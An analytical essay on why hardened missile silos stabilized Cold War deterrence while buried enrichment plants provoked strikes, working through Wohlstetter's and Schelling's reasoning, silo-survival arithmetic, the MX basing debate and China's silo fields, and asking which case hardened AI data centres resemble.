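# Why hardened missile silos stabilized deterrence while buried enrichment plants alarmed rivals, and which of the two hardened AI compute resembles

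## What hardening protects in a silo, an enrichment plant and a data centre

Hardening a site means protecting it against attack with concrete or rock, or by burying it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union hardened many of their long-range nuclear missiles by placing them in silos, which are vertical underground shafts with heavy lids. Governments have also hardened command posts, and a few have put uranium enrichment plants underground. Strategists now ask what would happen if a government hardened the data centres that produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

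Rivals have reacted very differently to hardened silos and hardened enrichment plants. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library), the two superpowers undertook to seek agreements that would "improve survivability" and to give "priority to highly survivable systems". Each accepted, in effect, that it was safer if the other side's missiles could survive an attack. Rivals have not accepted hardened enrichment plants in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) recounts that American and Israeli aircraft struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again from February 2026. The 2025 targets included Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

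Governments have put both missiles and enrichment plants under concrete or rock. The question is why hardening missiles reassured rivals while hardening enrichment plants alarmed them, and which reaction a hardened AI data centre would draw.

### What is inside

A missile silo holds a finished weapon. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles at three bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (LGM-30G)*. A 90-ton cover closes each shaft. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a brochure for a decommissioned site, describes missiles about three miles apart, in groups of ten around an underground control centre. Two people worked there in a capsule of concrete four feet thick that hung from shock absorbers. The spacing also helps protect the missiles, because an attacker has to aim at each silo separately.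 The U.S. Air Force's *LGM-30G Minuteman III* lists both dispersal and hardening as protection against attack.

None of this makes a silo invulnerable. According to the National Park Service's guide to the preserved Delta-09 silo, its designers planned for a near miss. How many silos would survive a real attack depends on the number and accuracy of the warheads. A steel liner in the launch tube shields the missile from electromagnetic effects and keeps flying chips of concrete from damaging it during launch, because the engineers were preparing for a launch from a silo that an attack had already damaged.

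A silo's contents also do not grow, so a rival who leaves the missile alone for a year faces the same missile, apart from any upgrades.

An enrichment plant differs in that its stock of material changes as the machines run. Uranium from the ground is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. Only the lighter one, uranium-235, can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes up 0.7 percent of the mixture. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), while weapons designers want about 90 percent or more. To raise the share, operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or faster. The heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, and the gas near the axis, now slightly richer in uranium-235, moves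 on to the next centrifuge. The small gains add up over a chain of hundreds or thousands of machines.

An operator who wants bomb material instead of reactor fuel continues the same process in the same kind of machine for longer, though not much longer. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that uranium enriched to 5 percent has already had 71 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach the 93 percent used in a weapon. The share is this high because natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for every useful one, and reactor fuel at 5 percent contains 19, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms.

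Holdren also compares the enrichment needed for reactors and for bombs. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can keep one large power reactor in fuel. Over a year, the same machines could do the enrichment for roughly 15 bombs of the simplest design, or about twice as many of a more efficient one. Specialists call this kind of capacity *nuclear latency*, meaning the ability to build nuclear weapons as distinct from having them. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats latency as a spectrum, with a uranium mine and a research reactor towards the low end and large-scale enrichment towards the high end. A country at the high end may not intend to build a bomb, but its machines look the same as those of a country that does.

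An AI data centre looks like a large warehouse from the outside. It holds long rows of racks full of specialised chips, which, together with their power, cooling and networks, are called *compute*. Compute is used for *training*, which produces a new AI model, and for *inference*, which runs a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question. The model that training produces is a file of numbers called the *model weights*.

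Data centres need far more electricity than silos or enrichment plants. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute (2026), note that training can occupy more than 100,000 chips at once and that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough for a city. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that enrich uranium for one large reactor draw about two megawatts, roughly a five-hundredth of that. A government can therefore put a centrifuge hall inside a hill without bringing in a city's worth of power. Data centres also depend on outside power, water and data lines, and Vogt and Kollars point out that an attacker can target those instead of the building.

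During a training run, rock over a data centre would protect the making of a model that does not yet exist, which is close to the case of the enrichment plant. While the building runs finished models, the rock would protect a working capability, and if a government's armed forces relied on those models, the silo would be the nearer comparison. The same chips can often do either job. The owner can also copy a finished model's weights to another site before an attack, which is impossible with missiles or enriched uranium. Bombing the building would then destroy the chips and any unfinished run but leave the finished model intact, though the owner would still need other chips to run it.

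The best-known example of buried computing belongs with the silos. The US government put the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, in operation since 1967, inside a granite mountain in Colorado so that its computing and communications could keep command and control working after a nuclear attack, according to the trade newsletter *Data Center Richness*. In 2026 Iranian missiles and drones hit three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Vogt and Kollars interpret those strikes as punishment of American companies and a warning of more to come. Because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from finishing a model, the strikes are weak evidence about how a government would treat a buried training site.

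### First strikes, second strikes and breakouts

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. One side might launch hundreds of missiles without warning at the other's silos, bomber bases and submarine ports. Targeting weapons rather than cities is called *counterforce*. A *second strike* is retaliation by the forces that survive, such as crews launching missiles from silos that still work.

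In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that only the ability to strike second deters an attack. He thought it was a mistake to compare the two sides' peacetime arsenals, because one obsolete bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground. He listed six hurdles for a retaliating force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Concrete around a missile helps with survival and a buried control centre helps with the decision, but the other four hurdles remain. Even the theory behind hardened forces never rested on hardening alone, and Wohlstetter wrote that shelters by themselves would not save the bombers of his day.

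*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when war looks likely. Suppose two nuclear powers have mobilised over a border dispute and both expect fighting within days. If each knows that the other could still destroy its cities after the best possible first strike, both can wait. Diplomats use the broader term strategic stability. The Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov (2022) traces that term to the arms talks of the late 1980s, where it replaced a vaguer formula of "equality and equal security", though Wohlstetter had worked out much of the reasoning thirty years earlier.

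By this reasoning, deterrence requires vulnerability as well as protection. The arms-control theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose influence *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) discusses, belonged to a school that wanted limits on both counterforce weapons and defences that could absorb a weakened retaliatory strike. Someone who held this view could welcome hardened silos for the other side's missiles and still object to missile defences for its cities. The superpowers restricted such defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. When Cold War governments accepted protection, they accepted it for the weapons that would carry out a retaliation.

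A *preemptive attack* is made because the opponent is thought to be about to strike, as when a government sees a rival fuelling its missiles and fires first. A *preventive attack* is made because the opponent will be stronger later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of the United States, which considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. People often use the two words interchangeably. The paper itself calls a future AI megaproject "vulnerable to preemptive attack", although a rival who bombed it before completion would be acting preventively.

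A country that hardens its forces should have less fear of an imminent strike once it knows they would survive one. But if it fears that an opponent will be stronger in five years, seeing that opponent start to build underground does not ease the fear and may well make it worse.

*Breakout* is a rapid move from a permitted or ambiguous capability to a decisive one, such as a bomb. A country that has made reactor fuel under inspection might expel the inspectors and feed its stock back through the centrifuges. *Breakout time* is how long this would take. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", as the Congressional Research Service reports. Both figures cover only the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning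 the uranium into a working device takes longer, and American officials estimated in 2022 and 2023 that this step would take from several months to about a year.

A *closing window* is the period before a target is hardened or completed, when an attack can still succeed. If an air force's bombs can reach a centrifuge hall near the surface but not the deeper hall that engineers are digging next to it, the window closes when the centrifuges move to the deeper hall. A *commitment problem*, a state's inability to make a believable promise not to use strength it will have later, underlies many closing windows. In a memorandum of June 2026, Iran reaffirmed to the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons. Its leaders may mean it, but they cannot bind their successors, who would inherit the engineers and whatever equipment and uranium had survived the bombing.

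### The usual answer, and some reasons to doubt it

The usual explanation is that hardening a silo protects a country's ability to retaliate, while hardening an enrichment plant protects a breakout, the final push to make material for a bomb. A rival that leaves a hardened silo alone is no worse off for waiting, because the missile inside threatens it chiefly if it attacks, so hardening removes a reason to attack. A rival that leaves a half-buried enrichment plant alone may find a year later that it can no longer stop a bomb, so hardening gives it a reason to attack soon.

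This claim still needs testing, because some silos and some buried plants don't fit it. The same 1990 statement that favoured survivable systems also singled out "heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs" for reduction. A MIRVed missile carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. The Soviet Union kept its heavy missiles in some of the hardest silos ever built, and this did not reassure Washington. Whether American policy followed the theory is also disputed. *Negotiating Primacy* states only that policymakers "allegedly" sought to make stability the basis of arms control. As for buried plants, some states have put weapons-related facilities underground without being attacked.

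The two cases are also hard to compare because they differ in more than what was protected. The United States and the Soviet Union could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and Iran could not. Perhaps nobody bombed a silo simply because its owner would have retaliated, whatever strategists thought about stability. It is also unclear how much of the alarm over Iran arose because its plants were underground. The Congressional Research Service dates the concern in Congress to the early 2000s and connects it with the building of centrifuge plants in general. An enrichment plant above ground would have worried the same people, though perhaps less urgently.

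Writers on AI have mostly compared hardened data centres to enrichment plants. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM). They want formal understandings against fortifying large data centres because "rumors alone can spark fears". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sceptical that MAIM would work, contains a similar warning that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attack, "a dangerously unstable situation". The comparison with an enrichment plant is natural for a site in the middle of a training run, but less obviously right for one running finished models that a government's own defences depend on.

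## How a hardened silo removes the reason to strike first

In the late 1950s most of the American weapons meant for retaliation were bombers, which were easy targets on the ground. Wohlstetter compared the cost of attacking them with the value of what an attack would destroy. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tanker aircraft and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. A Soviet intercontinental missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars might eliminate an entire unprotected squadron. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

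The United States could not solve this by buying more bombers, because the Soviet Union could buy the missiles to destroy them for a tenth of the money. Spreading the bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, since an extra base also cost far more than an extra missile. The Air Force could not protect its bombers by keeping them in the air either. They flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, according to congressional hearings in 1956, although many people believed that a third were in the air at any moment.

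### Why vulnerable forces invite attack

If a surprise attack destroyed most American bombers on their runways, the few left would have to get through alert air defences, and the damage to the Soviet Union might be bearable. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Wohlstetter thought its leaders might, in some circumstances, expect to lose considerably fewer people in a nuclear war they started.

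Soviet leaders might strike first even if an attack looked unattractive in itself, because they would compare it with the alternative. That might be defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe that spread to the Soviet Union, or an American attack they believed was coming. The more vulnerable American forces were, the less frightening a surprise attack would seem by comparison.

Vulnerable weapons could also make their owner look like an aggressor. In 1958 the United States was preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within reach of Soviet bombers and short-range missiles. Press reports suggested that the sites would have no bomb-resistant shelters. The missiles could not stand constantly ready to fire, because they needed liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the tanks for long. These weapons might do great damage in a surprise attack on Soviet bases but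 would probably not survive a Soviet surprise attack. Wohlstetter warned that Soviet planners might wrongly conclude that the West meant to use the missiles first, and that such a force "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war".

### Each side's fear of the other's fear

When both sides have vulnerable weapons, each is tempted to strike first and knows that the other is too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compares this to a burglary. A householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire first to save himself.

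In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, Schelling asked whether two rational governments' fears of attack could feed on each other until one of them struck. In his first worked model, each government receives 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one attacks, it gains 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5, so peace is the best outcome for both. He then gave each government some chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, perhaps by mistake or because its leaders are irrational.

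When each government has a 20 percent chance of acting erratically, restraint is worth 0.64 on average and a surprise attack is worth 0.4, so both hold back. When the chance is 80 percent for each, restraint is worth 0.04 and an attack 0.1, so both attack, although both would do better if they could commit to waiting. If only one government is that erratic, the steadier one attacks in self-defence, and the erratic one expects this and attacks too.

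In this model, suspicion does not affect what the governments choose until it passes a certain level, and then both attack. Schelling allowed that real leaders might still feel that a situation was explosive and act on that feeling, whether or not a calculation supported it.

The tipping point depends on how much a surprise attack gains. Call the attacker's gain, and the victim's equal loss, *a*. Call the chance that the opponent will attack regardless *p*. A surprise attack pays *a* if the opponent is holding back, so on average it is worth *a*(1 − *p*). Restraint pays 1 if the opponent also holds back and costs *a* if it does not, which averages (1 − *p*) − *ap*. Restraint is therefore the better choice as long as *p* is smaller than 1 − *a*. (Schelling's value of 0.64 is slightly lower than this sum gives, because he also counted each side's own chance of attacking by mistake. That does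 not change which choice is better.)

With Schelling's gain of 0.5, restraint is the better choice at any suspicion below 50 percent. If both sides leave their missiles exposed, a successful surprise attack is almost as good as peace. With *a* at an illustrative 0.9, a suspicion of just over 10 percent is enough to make striking first the better choice. If both sides harden their missiles and *a* falls to 0.1, the suspicion would have to pass 90 percent.

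### What protection changes

Hardening lowers the gain from surprise because the attacker destroys fewer weapons and the victim keeps enough to retaliate. Wohlstetter and Schelling both compared vulnerable forces to a gunfight in a Western, where the man who shoots first may walk away unhurt. Schelling argued that if each man could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing first or have much reason to fear that the other was about to.

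Protection also gives a government time to find out what is happening. By 1958 American bombers could take off on an uncertain warning because, under the "fail-safe" procedure, they turned back unless they received an order to continue. Nobody can reliably call back a missile, so its owner needs much better evidence before launching it, as Wohlstetter pointed out. That evidence takes longer to arrive, and an exposed missile may be destroyed before it does. The owner of a missile in a silo can wait to see whether an alarm is false.

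Bombers are safe for a while once they take off, but their crews tire and their fuel runs out. Schelling worried that the side with its planes in the air might strike before landing them, knowing that an opponent who had been preparing an attack could wait until they were down. A silo protects a missile equally well on a quiet day and in a crisis, so the missile's owner need not do anything in the crisis that looks like preparation for war.

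A government might therefore want its rival's missiles to be safe. If the rival fears a surprise attack on its forces, Schelling argued, then "we have to worry about it too", because the fear might lead the rival to attack first. He applied this to submarines, then the most promising hiding place for missiles. He thought the United States should perhaps not even wish to be the only country with submarines that no enemy could find. The US Navy had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, in case the Soviet Union found such methods first, but he suggested that Americans might hope the search would fail.

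Schelling also distinguished weapons by whether they give their owner a reason to strike first. At one extreme is a missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and too well protected for any enemy to destroy. Its owner loses nothing by holding it back. At the other extreme are weapons too exposed to survive an attack, and weapons so specialised in destroying enemy missiles on the ground that they would be almost useless once those missiles had launched. Most weapons fall in between. He doubted that governments could ban every weapon with some use in a first strike and still keep enough to promise retaliation. Exposed weapons seemed to him a better subject for negotiation, though it would be odd to insist that the Russians protect their own missiles.

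By this standard hardening is defensive, because it protects a missile without helping it hit a target. More accurate warheads, by contrast, make a first strike easier, and so do defences that shield the attacker's cities from retaliation. But the owner of a hardened missile can either keep it for retaliation against cities or fire it first at the other side's missiles, and a rival cannot tell from the silo which the owner intends.

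Another objection is that protection can make a country bolder. According to Winston Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in. Although the fortifications could not be used to attack, they would have made it safer for Germany to threaten its other neighbours. A government that welcomes its rival's silos similarly gives up some of its power to coerce that rival. Wohlstetter accepted that secure retaliatory forces would not prevent smaller wars, so he wanted the United States to spend more on conventional weapons.

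### How many silos survive

The argument so far assumes that hardening saves a useful number of missiles. Planners estimate this with a standard formula for the probability P that one warhead destroys one silo:

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the *lethal radius*, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. CEP is the *circular error probable*, the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land.

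The formula follows from how misses scatter. If a warhead's errors in distance and to the left or right are independent and follow the same bell curve, the chance that it lands outside a circle around the target shrinks exponentially with the square of the circle's radius. At a radius of one CEP, the chance is 0.5 by definition. At two CEPs it is 0.5 to the fourth power, about 6 percent, and at half a CEP it is 0.5 to the power of one quarter, about 84 percent. A silo survives if the warhead lands outside the lethal radius, so P is 1 minus the chance of that.

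Engineers measure a silo's hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand. Close to a nuclear explosion, the pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance. If a silo can withstand eight times the pressure, a warhead must therefore land within about half the distance to destroy it.

The table applies this to an illustrative force of 1,000 silos. In the middle column, the lethal radius equals the CEP. In the right-hand column, the silos are eight times harder and the attacker's missiles are unchanged.

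| | LR/CEP = 1 | LR/CEP = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one warhead destroys one silo | 50% | 16% |
| Silos left after one warhead each | 500 | about 840 |
| Silos left after two warheads each | 250 | about 710 |
| Silos left after four warheads each | about 60 | 500 |

If hardening halves the radius within which a hit destroys a silo, the area in which a hit is fatal falls to a quarter, and the attacker has to send four warheads per silo to do the damage that one did before. The number of warheads needed rises more slowly than the hardness because it depends on that area.

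These averages assume that every warhead works. If one in five fails, the chance of destroying the softer silo falls from 50 to 40 percent, and 600 silos survive the first round. With 1,000 separate shots, luck would rarely move the number of survivors more than about 30 from the average. An error in the planner's estimates matters more. If the attacker's missiles miss by 25 percent more than their tests suggested, about 640 of the softer silos survive instead of 500. An attacker cannot fully check their accuracy in advance, because nobody has ever fired 1,000 missiles at once.

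It would be a mistake to rely on this uncertainty for protection. Wohlstetter complained that some commentators treated American ignorance about Soviet missiles as a deterrent, when Soviet planners might know the accuracy of their own weapons quite well. He also pointed out that Soviet missiles would be more than twice as accurate against American bases in Europe and elsewhere near the Soviet Union as at intercontinental range. In the formula, halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling the lethal radius, and would reduce a silo's chance of surviving one warhead from 50 percent to about 6 percent.

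### One missile for one silo

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker can destroy at most one silo per missile fired. Unless every warhead works and lands close enough to destroy its silo, the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each and one attacks. If LR/CEP is 1, each missile has a 50% chance of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires everything has no missiles left, while its victim has 500. If it fires half, it has 500 left and the victim has 750. The more missiles the attacker fires, the further it falls behind. If the victim makes its silos eight times harder, an attack with all 1,000 missiles destroys only about 160 silos, which is more than six missiles fired for each silo destroyed. Attacking Wohlstetter's unprotected bomber squadron gave the attacker a ten-to-one advantage in money, but attacking silos that hold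 single-warhead missiles uses up more missiles than it destroys, at least until missiles become much more accurate or carry several warheads each.

A country that uses more missiles than it destroys in this exchange could still win the war if the victim had too few left to punish it. Deterrence therefore depends on how many missiles survive, and Schelling worked out how many shots it would take to bring that number below a safe minimum. In his example, the defender needs 100 missiles left for an adequate reply, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The formula gives the same even chance when LR equals CEP, so we can also calculate what would happen if the defender made its silos eight times harder. The numbers in both columns are illustrative.

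| Defender's missiles | Shots needed to leave 100, in Schelling's example | Shots needed if the silos are eight times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 200 | about 800 |
| 400 | about 800 | about 3,200 |
| 800 | about 2,400 | about 9,600 |

The number of shots an attacker needs grows faster than the number of missiles the defender has. The attacker needs one shot per missile against 200 missiles, but three per missile, or 2,400 in total, against 800. This assumes that it fires everything together or cannot see which silos it has already hit. If it could look between rounds and aim only at the surviving missiles, it would need about 1,400 shots against 800 missiles.

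Schelling concluded that a treaty allowing many missiles on both sides could be safer than one allowing few. A country might be able to disarm a rival that has a small force with two or three times as many missiles, but it might need ten times as many if both forces are large. Neither side then has to panic if it falls a little behind. He added that the calculation was too simplified to make a strong case for arms races.

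The size of the defending force also matters, because no silo is hard enough to protect a tiny one. Wohlstetter examined a journalist's claim that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union that had 10,000 missiles. He supposed that the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside a blast's crater. He still put the chance that one of them would survive at about one in a million. If the Soviet Union divided its missiles equally among the sites, each missile would need only about a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target to produce those odds.

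### How far the two sides accepted each other's protection

By the early 1960s some American defence analysts were arguing that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. In a 1960 essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) recommended "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely and less violent. He and Morton Halperin developed this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), treating arms control as something enemies could do together because neither wanted a nuclear war, even if they agreed about little else.

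Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, made a similar point publicly in 1962, when he told the journalist Stewart Alsop, for an article in the *Saturday Evening Post*, that the balance might be steadier once the Soviet Union, like the United States, had a secure second strike. His remark shows that the idea had reached the top of the American government, but it is weaker evidence of what the government would do. In June of that year McNamara had announced in a speech at Ann Arbor that in a nuclear war the United States would aim chiefly at Soviet military forces and try to spare cities, a strategy that works better if Soviet missiles are vulnerable. He also had little to lose by welcoming Soviet silos, since he could not prevent the Soviet Union from building them.

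The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is stronger evidence, because it limited what both governments could build. It barred each from deploying a missile defence that covered its whole territory. It allowed each two small defended areas, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each.

Schelling had already explained why an imperfect defence is more useful for missiles than for cities. Saving half of a country's missiles might be enough to deter an attack, while an even chance of surviving a large hydrogen bomb would be little comfort to Chicago's residents. Defending silos also does nothing to protect the owner's cities from retaliation if the owner starts a war.

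The danger of a nationwide defence depends on how many missiles it would have to stop. In the illustrative example, a first strike against the softer silos left 500 missiles, and a defence with 100 interceptors would stop at most 100 of them. If the strike had left only 80, the same interceptors might stop them all. A country with vulnerable missiles therefore has good reason to fear even a small missile defence built by a rival, which would worry a country with hard silos less.

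A 1974 protocol reduced each country's exceptions to one defended area. The United States chose its missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut the defence down in 1976, within months of bringing it into operation. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow. A defended city fits the theory less well than a defended missile field, but Moscow was also where Soviet leaders would have decided whether to retaliate. Wohlstetter had listed that decision among the things a retaliating force must be able to protect.

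Both governments had other reasons to sign. They doubted that a nationwide defence would work, and neither wanted to pay for a race to build one. The exceptions also matched what each was already building, so they may reflect convenience as much as strategy. Still, each agreed to leave nearly all of its own cities open to the other's missiles, which is easier for a government to accept if it expects its own missiles to survive.

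## When hardened missiles alarmed rivals

Through the 1960s and much of the 1970s, American planners could expect their silos to survive a Soviet attack, because Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to destroy them. Soviet engineers made their warheads more accurate and fitted several to each missile, and by 1983 a presidential commission thought the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos with only part of its force.

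### Accuracy against concrete

In the preceding section's example, about 840 of 1,000 hard silos survived an attack with one warhead per silo. The lethal radius was half the CEP, for instance 100 metres against 200. If the attacker then cuts the CEP to 50 metres, LR/CEP rises from 0.5 to 2, and a silo's chance of surviving falls from 84 percent to 0.5 to the fourth power, about 6 percent. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

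| CEP | LR/CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys one silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 0.5 | 16% | about 840 |
| 100 metres | 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 50 metres | 2 | 94% | about 60 |

To get back to 840 survivors, the defender would have to shrink the lethal radius to a quarter, which by the cube rule means building silos that withstand 64 times the blast pressure. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2026) notes that hardening a silo to 2,000 pounds per square inch, well over a hundred times normal air pressure, can probably cancel the threat from a missile of a given accuracy and power. If that missile became four times as accurate, the silo would have to withstand about 128,000 pounds per square inch to be as safe as before.

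An attacker's unreliable missiles help the defender only a little. If one warhead in five fails, 250 silos survive the first round, but a second warhead for each silo reduces that to about 60. The first explosion may, however, destroy the second warhead or throw it off course, an effect planners call *fratricide*.

### Ten warheads in one silo

Even at this accuracy, an attacker that fires 1,000 single-warhead missiles at 1,000 silos uses up all of them to destroy about 940.

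If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 100 missiles. It keeps 900, and the victim still has only 60. Those 60 might carry 600 warheads, enough for a terrible retaliation, but the attacker has plenty of missiles left to fire at them again. Even at the original poor accuracy, with a 16 percent chance per warhead, one missile's ten warheads would destroy 1.6 missiles on average, so an attacker would destroy more missiles than it fired.

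The ten-warhead missile is also a valuable target, since one hit on its silo destroys ten warheads. Its owner therefore has reason to fire it early, both to destroy many enemy silos and to avoid losing all ten warheads. Hardening reduces the risk of that loss for as long as the silo can survive an attack, but the missile remains just as dangerous to rivals.

### Soviet heavy missiles and the "window of vulnerability"

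The American alarm was about the more than 600 Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles listed in the *Report of the President’s Commission On Strategic Forces* (1983), by a panel under the retired general Brent Scowcroft. The Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles with over 5,000 warheads, against 1,047 American missiles with about 2,150. If each of its 308 SS-18s, the heaviest type, carried the ten warheads allowed by the unratified SALT II treaty, those missiles alone could aim almost three warheads at every American silo.

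The United States could not do the same. Only its 550 Minuteman III missiles were fairly accurate, and their warheads could seriously threaten only a small share of the Soviet Union's hardened targets. Most of those targets could also withstand the other American missiles.

The Congressional Budget Office (1978) had already examined how vulnerable American silos would be by the mid-1980s. Those who worried about this called the years before the United States could field something better a "window of vulnerability", a phrase Ronald Reagan took up in his 1980 presidential campaign. They imagined the Soviet Union destroying the silos with part of its force and keeping the rest aimed at American cities. The president would be left with submarine missiles too inaccurate to hit silos and bombers that needed hours to arrive. He would have to either attack Soviet cities and lose American ones, or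 give in. They also feared that, even without an attack, knowing they could win such an exchange might make Soviet leaders bolder in a dispute over Berlin or the Persian Gulf.

One weakness in this story is that an attacker must hit the bombers as well as the silos. The commission pointed out that Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit the bomber bases quickly, while missiles from the Soviet Union took much longer to reach the silos. If Soviet planners launched everything at once, nuclear weapons would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any reached the silos, and the United States could launch its missiles in between. If they timed the weapons to arrive together, the bombers would already have taken off. American submarines at sea would survive in either case. The commission therefore thought that the silos' vulnerability, taken alone, did not justify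 an emergency programme to fix it.

It still regarded the imbalance as dangerous. Its members feared that, in a crisis, Soviet leaders might think they could threaten or even start a limited war in Europe without an effective American reply. This fear of coercion came more from what the Soviet missiles could hit than from their hardened silos. Weaker silos would have made the SS-18s easier to destroy, but they would also have pressed Soviet leaders to fire the missiles at the first alarm. Americans therefore had much less reason to object to the silos than to the missiles.

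### Finding a home for the MX

The United States responded with a new missile, the MX, which weighed nearly 100 tons and carried ten accurate warheads. Deciding where to put it was difficult because in a normal silo it would be as valuable and exposed a target as an SS-18.

The Carter administration wanted to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters held missiles. With 23 shelters for each missile, an attacker would have to use 23 warheads to be sure of targeting the ten warheads on one missile. Covering every shelter once would have taken 4,600 warheads, most of what the Soviet land-based force carried. The commission thought this would work reasonably well, but the shelters needed so much land that local people fought the plan. The plan also depended on limits to Soviet warheads. Without those limits, the Soviet Union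 might add warheads as cheaply as the United States could add shelters.

In November 1982, Reagan announced that he preferred to put 100 missiles in 100 new silos placed very close together. Incoming warheads would have to arrive so close to one another that the early explosions might destroy the later warheads, an effect called fratricide. The plan required silos hard enough that one warhead could not destroy two of them. Engineers had not yet shown that they could build such silos, and they did not fully understand fratricide. The commission also considered aircraft on continuous patrol and bases deep underground, but neither could have been ready in that decade.

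Its members offered a compromise in April 1983. They recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos and starting work on a much smaller missile, of about 15 tons, that might be carried on trucks or kept in silos. Each small missile would have only one warhead, so an attacker could never destroy more than one warhead with a single shot. The members also wanted treaties to limit warheads instead of launchers, because limits on launchers had encouraged both governments to build large missiles and put as many warheads as possible on each.

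The proposal contradicted the commission's own goal of making each target worth less, because it put 1,000 warheads in 100 silos that the commission considered vulnerable. The commission defended the plan partly by arguing that 1,000 warheads were too few to destroy all of the nearly 1,400 Soviet missiles along with the command posts. It also argued that cancelling the MX after spending over $5 billion would make the United States look irresolute and remove a reason for Soviet negotiators to compromise. A good deal of the case for the MX depended on these arguments about bargaining.

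In a 1983 critique kept by the Belfer Center, Steven Miller called the findings "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more". Reagan argued in *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile*, sent to Congress in 1985, that the deployment would make the world more stable. Congress was not fully persuaded. The plan shrank from 200 missiles that could survive an attack to 50 in vulnerable silos (Zwart, 2012). President George H.W. Bush cancelled the single-warhead missile in 1992, before it entered service.

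### China's silo fields

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, found a very large construction site in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. They had spent weeks studying commercial satellite photographs, according to *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a Washington Post story reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* says that they counted 119 silos, that the Federation of American Scientists found about 110 more near Hami in July, and that a US Air Force research institute reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia, in August. The third field has about 90 silos, which brings the total to around 320. China had previously kept about 18 missiles in silos.

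Even the discoverers did not agree on the purpose. Lewis and Eveleth pointed out in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that satellites can easily find silos and accurate missiles can destroy them. Lewis leaned strongly towards a "shell game" like the American shelter plan, with fewer missiles than silos, while Eveleth was neutral. China had reportedly studied such a plan in the 1980s, and it had built decoy silos before. In The War Zone's *Is China Reviving America's Cold War-Era "Shell Game" ICBM Deployment Strategy?*, Lewis also said that China wanted enough missiles to survive an American first strike and still get through American missile defences. The two explanations are compatible, since a shell game would help missiles survive a first strike.

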